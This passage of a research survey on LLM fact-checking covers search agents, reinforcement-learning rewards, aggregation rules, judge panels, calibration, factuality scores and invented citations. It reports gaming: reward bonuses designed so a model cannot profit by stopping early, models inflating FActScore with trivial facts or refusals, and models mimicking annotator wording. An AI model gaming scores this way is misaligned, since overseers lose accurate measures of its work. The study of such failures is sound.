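| Model | DEFAME | SkillCheck | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
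| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 2.2 |

Both GPT models date from 2024. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained less, and Qwen's gain may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may need less advice on how to search.

Most of the gain came from using the files during the search. Both GPT models gained 3.0 points when they had the files only at that stage. Giving them AFP's original documents instead of the files, at both stages, added only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues suggest that the originals are hard for a model to act on because they mix broad principles with procedures meant for people.

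GPT-4o mini with the files was 3.4 points more accurate than GPT-4o without them, and cost about 61% less ($0.0043 per claim instead of $0.0111). But the files made GPT-4o mini about six times as expensive to run, up from $0.0007 per claim, because it had to read about nine times as much text. Without the files, GPT-4o mini was within 1.4 points of GPT-4o.

The files seem to help more on the open web. On 199 claims from ClaimReview2024+, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7.0 points for the three models that could read images, but GPT-4o reached only 60.1%.

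They can also make the agent too strict. One AVeriTeC claim was that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas. DEFAME found estimates of 53% to 54%, accepted them as close enough, and correctly answered "supported". SkillCheck ran six queries for an official 2020 figure, found none, and answered "not enough information".

### Training an agent to search

A model can also learn from its own attempts when to search and when to stop. In reinforcement learning, it tries each claim several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, this way. The model could search, open pages or answer, with at most 30 searches and page visits per claim.

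The small model first learned from 4,361 successful runs by a larger search model. In each run, GPT-5.1 reviewed every step after the first, and the larger model had to choose again if it tried to stop without enough evidence. The small model then trained with reinforcement learning on 7,483 examples that it didn't yet get right every time.

A correct verdict earned one point, and a short search could earn a bonus of up to 0.15. Runs of three or fewer actions got no bonus, so the model couldn't earn it by giving up early. For longer runs, the bonus halved with every two actions beyond the shortest correct run that took more than three. If that run took five actions, for example, a run of nine got a quarter of the full bonus.

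The trained model used an average of 9.1 actions per claim, compared with 2.3 for the original Qwen3-8B. Averaging its accuracy separately over familiar and unfamiliar datasets shows where the training helped:

| System | Three datasets used in training | Three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, same tools, no extra training | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| OpenFC | 84.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with its own web search | 73.8% | 56.1% |
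| DEFAME with GPT-5.1 | 58.3% | 48.5% |

The test claims in both columns were new. OpenFC beats GPT-5.4 by a large margin only on the datasets whose style and labels it had learned. It matches GPT-5.4 on the others, which is still impressive for such a small model.

Rewarding only the verdict can teach a model to neglect the evidence. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained four small Qwen models to write questions about a claim, search for the answers and then give a verdict, in at most 12 steps. They also rewarded questions and answers that resembled those of AVeriTeC's annotators. Without these extra rewards, verdict accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower, while the AVeriTeC score, which also requires adequate evidence, was 7 to 17 points lower. The extra rewards may have raised the score partly by teaching the models to imitate the annotators' wording, because both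 the rewards and the score measure resemblance to it.

### One claim, four searches

An agent might be asked to check the claim "An independent study found that Waymo's cars crash 82% less than human drivers." Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The agent has to find out whether the study was independent, which crashes it counted and whether the difference was 82%. The claim and the queries below are invented for this example, but the pages are real.

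The first query, "How often do Waymo cars crash compared with human drivers?", returns Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), which quotes a company statement about "an 82% reduction compared to human drivers". The statement is about crashes that caused injuries, and it comes from Waymo, so it would be careless for an agent to answer "supported" and stop just because the number matches.

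The agent therefore checks who carried out the analysis behind Waymo's 82% figure. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reported that Waymo did the analysis itself, comparing injury crashes with those of comparable human drivers. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) also attributes the safety findings to Waymo's research. The agent should not count these articles as separate confirmations of the figure, since they all rely on Waymo.

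Next, the agent searches for "independent study Waymo crash rate human drivers" and finds such a study. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The agent computes 1 − 1.28/4.06 ≈ 0.68, which matches the 68% in the headline.

That is an average, so the 82% might still be the result for one city. The last query is "independent Waymo crash study results by city". ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) attributes the study to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and reports crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, none of which matches the 82%.

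| Part of the claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The study was independent | The 82% comes from Waymo's own analysis (Slashdot, Fortune) | refuted |
| It counted crashes in general | The 82% covers only crashes with injuries (Slashdot, Fortune) | refuted |
| The difference was 82% | Waymo reports 82% (Slashdot), but the independent study found 68% (TechSpot) | true only of Waymo's analysis |

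The verdict is "refuted", because readers would assume the claim refers to the analysis that produced the 82% figure, and Waymo did that analysis itself. A very strict judge might answer "not enough information", since another independent study could have found 82%, just as a Colombian singer could also be Canadian. Either way, the agent should report that Waymo's own analysis shows 82% fewer injury crashes and that an independent study shows 68% fewer crashes.

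### Stopping early, repeating searches and drifting

An agent can go wrong by stopping as soon as a page seems to agree with the claim, as the first page in the Waymo example shows. DEFAME's rule doesn't prevent this, because a mistaken "supported" ends the search. Braun and colleagues found that DEFAME sometimes answered "supported" after finding an image that matched the claim's wording, even if it wasn't the image in the claim.

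Strong models make this mistake too. When Usmanova and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 ask for a second search, it did so for only 16 of 63 AVeriTeC claims, even though it was wrong about most of them after one search. A designer can require at least one search for counter-evidence before the agent may answer "supported". More pages may not help if they all copy one false report. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning follow such copies.

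Agents also repeat themselves. Xie and colleagues saw models resend the same query even after being told to look for new information. A prompt asking for more varied queries didn't improve the results, but ending the search when two queries or sets of results in a row were almost the same cut search costs by a third without lowering the F1 scores. The evidence may still be insufficient when the search ends, so the agent needs to be able to answer "not enough information", which FIRE can't do because it only answers true or false.

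Training can also reduce repetition. In Wang and colleagues' tests on claims about numbers, the original Qwen3-8B made exact repeats 1.08% of the time. The rate rose to 8.27% after the first stage of training, then fell to 0.19% during reinforcement learning, so most of the repetition that reinforcement learning removed had come from the first stage.

An agent drifts when it checks something other than the claim. In the Waymo example, it might start checking whether the cars are safer than human drivers, find that both studies support this, and answer "supported". DEFAME made a similar mistake when checking a claim that Amy Coney Barrett said at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. Chen and colleagues report that DEFAME found she had held up a blank notepad, and that it treated this as support for the quotation. SkillCheck searched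 for the quotation itself, found no primary source, and correctly answered "refuted".

To guard against drift, the model can restate the claim before it reasons about the evidence, as Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) have it do in *RW-Post*. The system can also clear the search results from the prompt after each question and keep only the answer, as Yang and colleagues do. An agent can also learn from its mistakes without retraining. Gong and colleagues' agent reviews its own runs for premature verdicts and redundant searches, and the system uses these reviews to revise the prompt. All of these designs should keep the original wording of the claim in the record.

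## Combining findings into a verdict, and declining to give one

Once the judge has returned a verdict on each sub-claim, the system has to turn them into one verdict on the whole claim. The usual rule is strict:

- refuted, if the evidence refutes any part
- supported, if the evidence supports every part
- not enough information, in all other cases

*DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check claims by asking questions about their parts, and states this rule in the prompt for the model that combines the answers. Under the rule, "Port Ellery, the largest town in the county, used less water in 2024 than in 2023" is refuted if another town is larger, even if the main point about water is right. That is correct for a sentence that joins its parts with "and", but the reader learns more if the system also lists the verdict on each part.

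A claim that uses "or", such as "The utility replaced its pipes or lowered the pressure", needs only one supported part. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), a model writes the claim as a logical formula with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and software works out the verdict from the formula. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) tested models on compound answers to commonsense questions. It found that one wrong judgment about a part can make the overall judgment wrong for an "and" or "neither/nor" answer, while the overall judgment of an "or" answer can still be right despite some wrong judgments about its parts.

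The formulas in *TRUST Agents* treat "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", which makes the sentence true whenever A is false, and few readers would accept that. When the software can't read a formula, it takes a majority vote over the claim's parts, so a claim with four true parts and one false part would pass.

### How errors grow with the number of parts

Suppose every part of a claim is true. For each part, the judge answers "supported" 90% of the time, "not enough information" 6% of the time and "refuted" 4% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The strict rule then gives these verdicts on the whole claim:

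| Parts | Supported (0.90ⁿ) | Not enough information | Refuted (1 − 0.96ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 59% | 22% | 18% |
| 20 | 12% | 32% | 56% |

So a judge that is right about nine parts in ten would refute most true claims of twenty parts. Its accuracy on false claims would also overstate how well it finds the false part, since refuting a false claim counts as a success even when the reason is wrong. If one of the twenty parts is false and the judge notices this 60% of the time, the rule still refutes the claim 82% of the time, because the judge will often wrongly refute one of the other 19.

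The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because the parts of a claim share a subject, a judge and often the same passages. If the search returns a page about Port Emery instead of Port Ellery, the page may contradict every part at once. If mistakes always occurred together, the rule would refute only 4% of true claims, however many parts they had. Real systems with this error rate probably refute between 4% and 56% of true claims with twenty parts.

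But the error rate can be much higher than 4%. In a test by Akhter and colleagues, Qwen3-14B labelled 24% of the sub-claims of news rumours false, and only 28% of those labels were right. One reason is that fewer than 9% of the sub-claims were false, so even a moderate rate of false alarms produced more wrong labels than right ones. Akhter and colleagues had a model combine the labels and did not test the strict rule, which would have refuted many true claims.

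A simple precaution is to search for evidence on a refuted part and judge it again before letting it decide the verdict. If the second check were independent of the first, the 4% would fall to 0.16% and the 56% to 3%. But the same model with the same search engine will repeat some of its mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

### When sources disagree about the same part

The strict rule doesn't apply to several sources that report on the same part. Suppose four news articles report that the Port Ellery utility cut leaks by a fifth in 2024, and the regulator reports a cut of 8%. The verdict depends on the rule:

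| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | supported, 4 to 1 |
| Threshold: at least 75% of sources must support the claim | supported, with 80% |
| Veto: any contradiction overrides support | refuted |
| Weighting, if the regulator is right 90% of the time and each newspaper 60% | refuted, 2.2 to 1.6 |
| Weighting, if the regulator is right 80% of the time and each newspaper 60% | supported, 1.6 to 1.4 |

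The weight of a source that is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is the best choice if the sources err independently and the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. As the last two rows show, the verdict can depend on whether the regulator is right 80% or 90% of the time, which nobody knows precisely. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) notes more generally that weighting is the same as a majority vote when all sources are equally reliable, and beats it only when the estimates of reliability are good. Those estimates usually require people to check facts by hand.

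*EdgeJury* (2026) compares a claim with answers from several small models and labels it "consistent" only if at least three answers support it and none contradicts it. If any answer contradicts the claim, the label is "contradicted", and in all other cases it is "uncertain". This rule suits a system for which approving a false claim is the worst mistake, but a single wrong answer can get a true claim labelled "contradicted".

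None of these rules detects whether all four articles repeat the utility's press release. If they do, there are only two independent sources, one on each side, and the right verdict is "conflicting evidence" unless the system can explain the difference, for example because the two figures cover different areas. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) argues for modelling agreement and disagreement between sources, as journalists do when they look for corroboration.

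### Asking several judges

Models can also vote on a verdict, but voting can add little accuracy when they make the same mistakes. If nine judges were each right about two-thirds of the time and made different mistakes, a majority vote would be right far more often than any of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged each pair as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

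The reason is that the models made the same mistakes. Kohli measures this with a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the nine judges count as 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy brought the panel's accuracy to only 72.2%, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

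People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67.

Newer and more accurate models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Individually, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A larger panel that also included weaker open models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges but was right only 91.5% of the time, so diversity alone doesn't justify adding a weaker judge.

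More elaborate voting rules may not be worth using either. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that chooses among a plain majority, a 75% threshold and two rules that discount judges with shared weaknesses. It chose the plain majority on each of eight fact-checking datasets.

### A larger model, five readings or a tribunal

A system can also spend the extra computing power on a larger model, or divide the work between several roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared both options with voting, using 300 AVeriTeC claims. No system could search. For each claim, they all received the same passages, usually eight, which mixed the claim's annotated evidence with evidence written for other claims. The judge's prompt included the strict rule and an instruction that conflicting evidence should be "exposed, not outvoted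 by repeated or copied passages".

For the vote, the same model judged each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time. The procedure with several roles, which they call a Tribunal, works like this:

1. An advocate looks for the strongest case and a challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both quote passages and state whether these support or refute the claim.
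2. Software checks that each quotation really appears in the passage.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing who proposed it or what it was supposed to prove, and decides what it shows.
4. Software keeps a finding only if the auditor agrees with the proposer, and derives the verdict from the findings that remain. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

| System | Right verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
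|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 3,754 |
| Judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 3,824 |
| Judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 3,909 |
| Judge, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 3,585 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, six combinations of models | 153 to 164 | 16,510 to 17,876 |
| Qwen 9B judge, with the 9B Tribunal's verdict replacing its own when there was one | 195 | about 21,000 |

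The larger judges did worse mainly because they more often answered "not enough information". One claim named two men who threw bacon at a mosque and were sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted this evidence, as the annotators had, while the 27B and Gemma judges called it insufficient. Their answer is arguably better, since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed the prompt with the 9B model, and they ran all the models in compressed form with reasoning switched off. The result is a good reason to test a larger model before paying for it, but it doesn't show that larger models are worse at judging claims.

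The vote of five got ten more verdicts right than the single judge. This gain is small, given that reordering the passages alone changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims.

The Tribunal did badly alone because it abstained on almost half the claims. Some of these abstentions were avoidable. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the single judges refuted the claim. In the Tribunal run with the 27B model in every role, both proposers and the auditor also agreed that the figures refuted it. But the Tribunal abstained because a software rule required the claim to state the period of any comparison, and the claim didn't state one. The other five versions of the Tribunal also abstained.

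Replacing the judge's verdicts with the 9B Tribunal's corrected 16 mistakes and introduced seven. The resulting score of 195 is practically the same as the vote's, though the Tribunal used slightly more tokens. The Tribunal also produces a list of quotations that a person can inspect, but nobody has yet checked how often they justify its verdicts.

The outcome depended on the choice of auditor and hardly at all on the choice of proposers. Tribunals with the same auditor but different proposers reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims. Tribunals with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes did so on 72% to 75%. Even Nemotron, the weakest judge, did no visible harm as a challenger. This makes sense because the proposers can only suggest quotations, and the auditor decides what they mean.

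Using an auditor from another company didn't make the judgments more independent. As single judges, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's 27B Qwen were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The largest gain from replacement came from combining the hesitant 27B judge with a Tribunal that had 27B proposers and the more decisive 9B auditor. This raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186, the same number the 9B judge gets alone.

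Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims (14%) and the 27B judge on 21 (7%). The two Tribunals they tested fell in between. Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the annotators', so some of the passages may have been relevant after all, or the models may have answered from memory. Other verdicts were plainly baseless. The 9B Tribunal refuted the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365, and the software accepted the quotation because it was real.

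All four models are open-weight and of modest size, and the claims come from one dataset. The sample also has an unusually large share of the two hardest labels, "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence", with 45 claims each. This hurts the Tribunal, which almost never returns "conflicting evidence". The passages were the annotators' own short answers, which are easier to read than web pages. In an earlier test with retrieved pages, the 9B judge got only 39 of 100 claims right, the Tribunal 36, and the judge with replacement 42.

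### Debate between models

Other researchers report larger gains from having models argue. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, describe DebateCV, in which one model argues that the evidence supports the claim, another argues that it refutes it, and a moderator decides when to stop and what the verdict is. These are the results on 500 AVeriTeC claims:

| System | Accuracy, annotated evidence | Accuracy, retrieved evidence |
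|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single judge | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o, majority of three | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o, two models cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate, GPT-4o as untrained moderator | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| Debate, Llama 3.1 8B as untrained moderator | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained single judge | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate, Llama 3.1 8B as trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% |

Debate clearly beats a single untrained judge, but it beats cooperation by less than a point, so the benefit may come from a second reading rather than the argument. Training makes a much bigger difference. It raised the score of the debate with Llama as moderator by about 15 points on annotated evidence and 19 on retrieved evidence. A single Llama judge trained on the same dataset came within three points of the trained debate. With retrieved evidence, all the untrained systems scored below the 61% that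 always answering "refuted" would get on these claims.

Debate can still help with particular claims. One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a US Supreme Court Justice on 26 October 2020. The single judge answered "conflicting evidence" because some sources gave 27 October. In the debate, the model arguing against the claim cited the later date, and the moderator identified it as the day she took office, not the day she was confirmed.

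Untrained moderators also avoid taking sides. With Llama as moderator, the false-positive rate for "conflicting evidence" was 26.2% before training and 1.5% afterwards. He et al. think the moderator may be trying to agree with both debaters. The Tribunal's many abstentions look similar, but the software's rules partly caused them.

On balance, the evidence favours a simple vote over debate for someone who can't train a model. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most of the gain from debate came from a majority vote over the models' first answers, and in which debate did no better than repeated answers from one model at the same cost. Debate therefore needs to be compared with these simpler methods as well as with a single answer.

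### What a system gains by abstaining

A system that may abstain needs two scores. Coverage is the share of claims that it decides, and selective error is the share of those decisions that are wrong:

coverage = decided claims / all claims

selective error = wrong decisions / decided claims

A system can usually lower its selective error by deciding fewer claims. The table shows this for three of the tests. Their figures are not comparable because the claims differ. In Kohli's test, "neither" counts as a decision.

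| Test | System | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine judges, majority | 100% | 28% |
| Kohli | Nine judges, only unanimous verdicts | 32% | 9% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 71% | 23% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Judge, Qwen 9B | 68% | 25% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Tribunal, Qwen 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Judge, Qwen 27B | 49% | 19% |
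| Pavlíček and colleagues | Judge, Nemotron 30B | 26% | 28% |
| Yang | GPT-5.4 with web search | 100% | 2% |
| Yang | GPT-5.4 with four tools, may abstain | 94% | 2% |

Nemotron gave verdicts on the fewest claims in its test and still had the highest error, so abstaining helps only if a system does it on the claims it would get wrong. In Yang's test, abstaining on six of the 95 claims didn't lower the error.

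Software rules can make a system abstain on claims it would have judged correctly. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues used rules that changed a judge's verdict to "not enough information" whenever the judge's own assessment of the passages didn't support that verdict. On 100 AVeriTeC claims with annotated evidence, this cut correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The most harmful rule required an extra check of any claim about what someone said. It blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered the rule because it treated "states" as a verb.

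Another rule caught five real errors across the three datasets but didn't correct them. In each case, the judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted but gave the verdict "supported". The rule changed all five verdicts to abstentions, whereas taking the verdict from the judge's own assessment of each passage would have made them all correct.

How often a system should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with an abstention. If a wrong verdict does ten times as much harm, the system should give a verdict only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. This requires a reliable estimate of that chance.

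### Why a stated confidence may be wrong

Many systems have the judge state its confidence as a number. The judge is well calibrated if it is right on 90% of the claims for which it states 90%, and so on for other values. To measure this, researchers group claims by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of claims in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

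Suppose a judge assigns 95% confidence to its verdicts on 60 claims and gets 48 right (80%), and assigns 70% confidence to its verdicts on 40 others and gets 26 right (65%). Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the share of claims at each confidence level, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. If the 95% figure were accurate, about 3 of the 60 verdicts would be wrong, but 12 are.

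Yang measured a calibration error of 0.051 for the agent with four tools and 0.010 for the same model with web search alone (lower is better). The four-tool agent also had a worse Brier score, 0.039 against 0.021. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to a claim and the truth (1 or 0).

However, much of the gap may come from how these measures treat abstention. The calibration error counts every abstention as a wrong answer. The Brier score treats each one as a probability of 0.5, so the six abstentions add 0.016 to the score, nearly the whole difference between the two systems. The results therefore don't show that the extra tools made the agent's confidence in its decisions less reliable.

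A model's stated confidence can be wrong because the model generates it as text, like the rest of its answer. Unless training or a later adjustment ties the number to how often the model is right, "95%" may mean only that the answer sounds certain. The number may also reflect confidence that a passage supports the claim, which can be justified even when the passage is false or about another town. A model that is well calibrated on Wikipedia claims may still be overconfident about rumours, where the evidence is worse.

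A designer should therefore choose the cut-off by running the system on a few hundred claims with known verdicts, similar to those it will check in use, and finding the stated confidence above which it is right often enough. The designer has to repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the kind of claim changes. Disagreement between judges can also help identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 91% of the pairs on which all nine models agreed and on only 63% of the others.

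## Checking answers and research reports written by other models

Models write long texts much faster than people can check them. A half-page answer may contain fifty facts, and a research report, which an agent writes with citations after searching the web, may contain hundreds. Few of these texts are entirely right, so a single verdict on a whole text gives little information. Researchers usually split the text into sub-claims, check each one and combine the verdicts into a score.

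### Scores for long answers

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed the simplest score, which is the share of sub-claims that a chosen source supports:

FActScore = supported sub-claims / all sub-claims

FActScore splits biographies written by models into short factual claims and measures the percentage that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all the models made more mistakes towards the end of a biography. Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so the paper also introduces an automatic version, whose scores differed from the human ones by less than two points.

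The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a sub-claim, that all sub-claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but even there "unsupported" doesn't always mean "false". Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts. Seven were missing from pages that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, three were annotators' mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent.

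FActScore also doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. A model can raise its score by writing only what it is sure of, or by refusing to answer. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average, but *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) counts them as fully supported. One of its models refused 252 of 500 requests for a biography and scored 76.4%, although only 56.2% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported. With ordinary training, the same base model refused four requests and scored 34.1%, but it gave about twice as many supported claims.

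SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, uses Google results instead of Wikipedia and penalises short answers. Its score, F1@K, combines precision with a kind of recall, where K is the number of supported facts an answer needs for full recall:

precision = supported / all

recall = supported / K, or 1 if the answer has more than K supported facts

F1@K is the ordinary F1 score of these two numbers.

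Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported sub-claims, and K is 64. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.80, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and its F1@K is 0.70. With K at 40, the same answer would score 0.89.

The choice of K therefore matters a lot, and researchers choose it differently. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the median number of facts in the answers compared, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported facts. Both medians depend on which models are compared, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

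### SAFE against human raters

SAFE splits an answer into facts, rewrites each to stand alone, drops the irrelevant ones and searches Google several times for each of the rest. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It was also about 20 times cheaper than the human raters. DeepMind described this kind of performance as "superhuman".

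The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He had a point, because the raters were crowd workers and the comparison didn't measure performance against professional fact-checkers.

Later work found faults in SAFE at several steps. It reads only the snippets on the search results page, not the pages themselves. In an example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE called the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays unsupported because the snippets didn't show the several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page that support it. In *VeriFact* (2025), annotators found that 12.68% of the facts SAFE extracted were incomplete. About half of those had lost a condition, which can turn a true statement into a false one.

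Song and colleagues built VeriScore to fix the extraction. It reads each sentence with its neighbours, extracts only verifiable claims, and runs one search per claim. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred SAFE's claims only 26 times. But VeriScore also relies on snippets, and it labels claims only as supported or unsupported. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found that the results didn't support 144 of them but contradicted only nine of those. A correct answer can therefore get a low VeriScore because the search failed.

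### How trivial facts inflate a score

A model can improve any of these scores by stating the obvious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that an answer repeating "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect FActScore. They trained models to write trivial or repetitive text, and these models could easily score over 80% without conveying any real knowledge.

This can also happen without any intent to cheat, when the splitting step produces overlapping sub-claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one statement into the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

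Adding recall to the score makes the problem worse, because trivial facts count towards K. If the answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported sub-claims gains 20 trivial true ones, its precision rises from 0.80 to 0.86, recall from 0.625 to 0.94, and F1@K from 0.70 to 0.90.

CORE, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, filters the sub-claims before the system checks them. It never keeps two sub-claims if one entails the other, so only one of the Longwood House claims could survive. It also gives each sub-claim a weight for how surprising it is, given facts that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists":

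weight = −log P(sub-claim | obvious facts)

Suppose a biography states that an engineer is a person, which has a probability of 0.99, and that she designed the Port Ellery reservoir, which has a probability of 0.02. These sub-claims have weights of 0.01 and 3.9. CORE selects the set of compatible sub-claims with the highest total weight, and only those count towards the score.

The filter also makes a score depend less on which method split the answer. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the filter to the output of several splitting methods, and an average of 19 to 25 sub-claims per answer remained for each method.

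### Four questions about a citation

A research report gives the checker something that a plain answer lacks, which is a link for many of its sentences. But a citation can fail in several ways. Take the invented sentence "Port Ellery cut its leaks by a fifth in 2024", with a link at the end:

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the cited page exist? | The address looks like one of the utility's pages, but there was never a page there. |
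| Is the page on the topic? | The page is about water prices. |
| Does the page support the sentence? | The page is about leaks in 2024, but reports a cut of 8%. |
| Is the sentence true? | The page reports a cut of a fifth, but the utility later corrected the figure to 8%. |

A program can answer the first question by requesting the page. The second and third need a judge to read the page, and the fourth usually needs a new search. A report that does well on the easy questions may still do badly on the hard ones.

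### References that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links from ten models. If a link was dead, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They counted the link as out of date if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't.

Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links lower bounds, but some could be too high because the test also counts a real page as invented if it has disappeared and nobody archived it.

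The two research agents in the test invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simpler search. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented only 3.5%. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links were to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it had found them in a search. Four simpler OpenAI models had no out-of-date links, so every dead link they gave was probably invented.

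Links are easy to check automatically. Rao and colleagues gave newer models a tool that tests a link and looks it up in a web archive, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% for GPT-5.1 seems too low, since the tool still classed 1.8% of the links in its final answers as probably invented. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or asked for payment. A small model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected.

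A simpler safeguard is to let the agent cite only pages that appear in its search record. This prevents invented links, but the agent can still cite real pages that don't support the sentence.

### Working links to pages that don't support the sentence

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. One judge decided whether each page was on the topic and another whether it supported the sentence. These are seven of the 11 commercial models:

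| Model | Link works | On the topic | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
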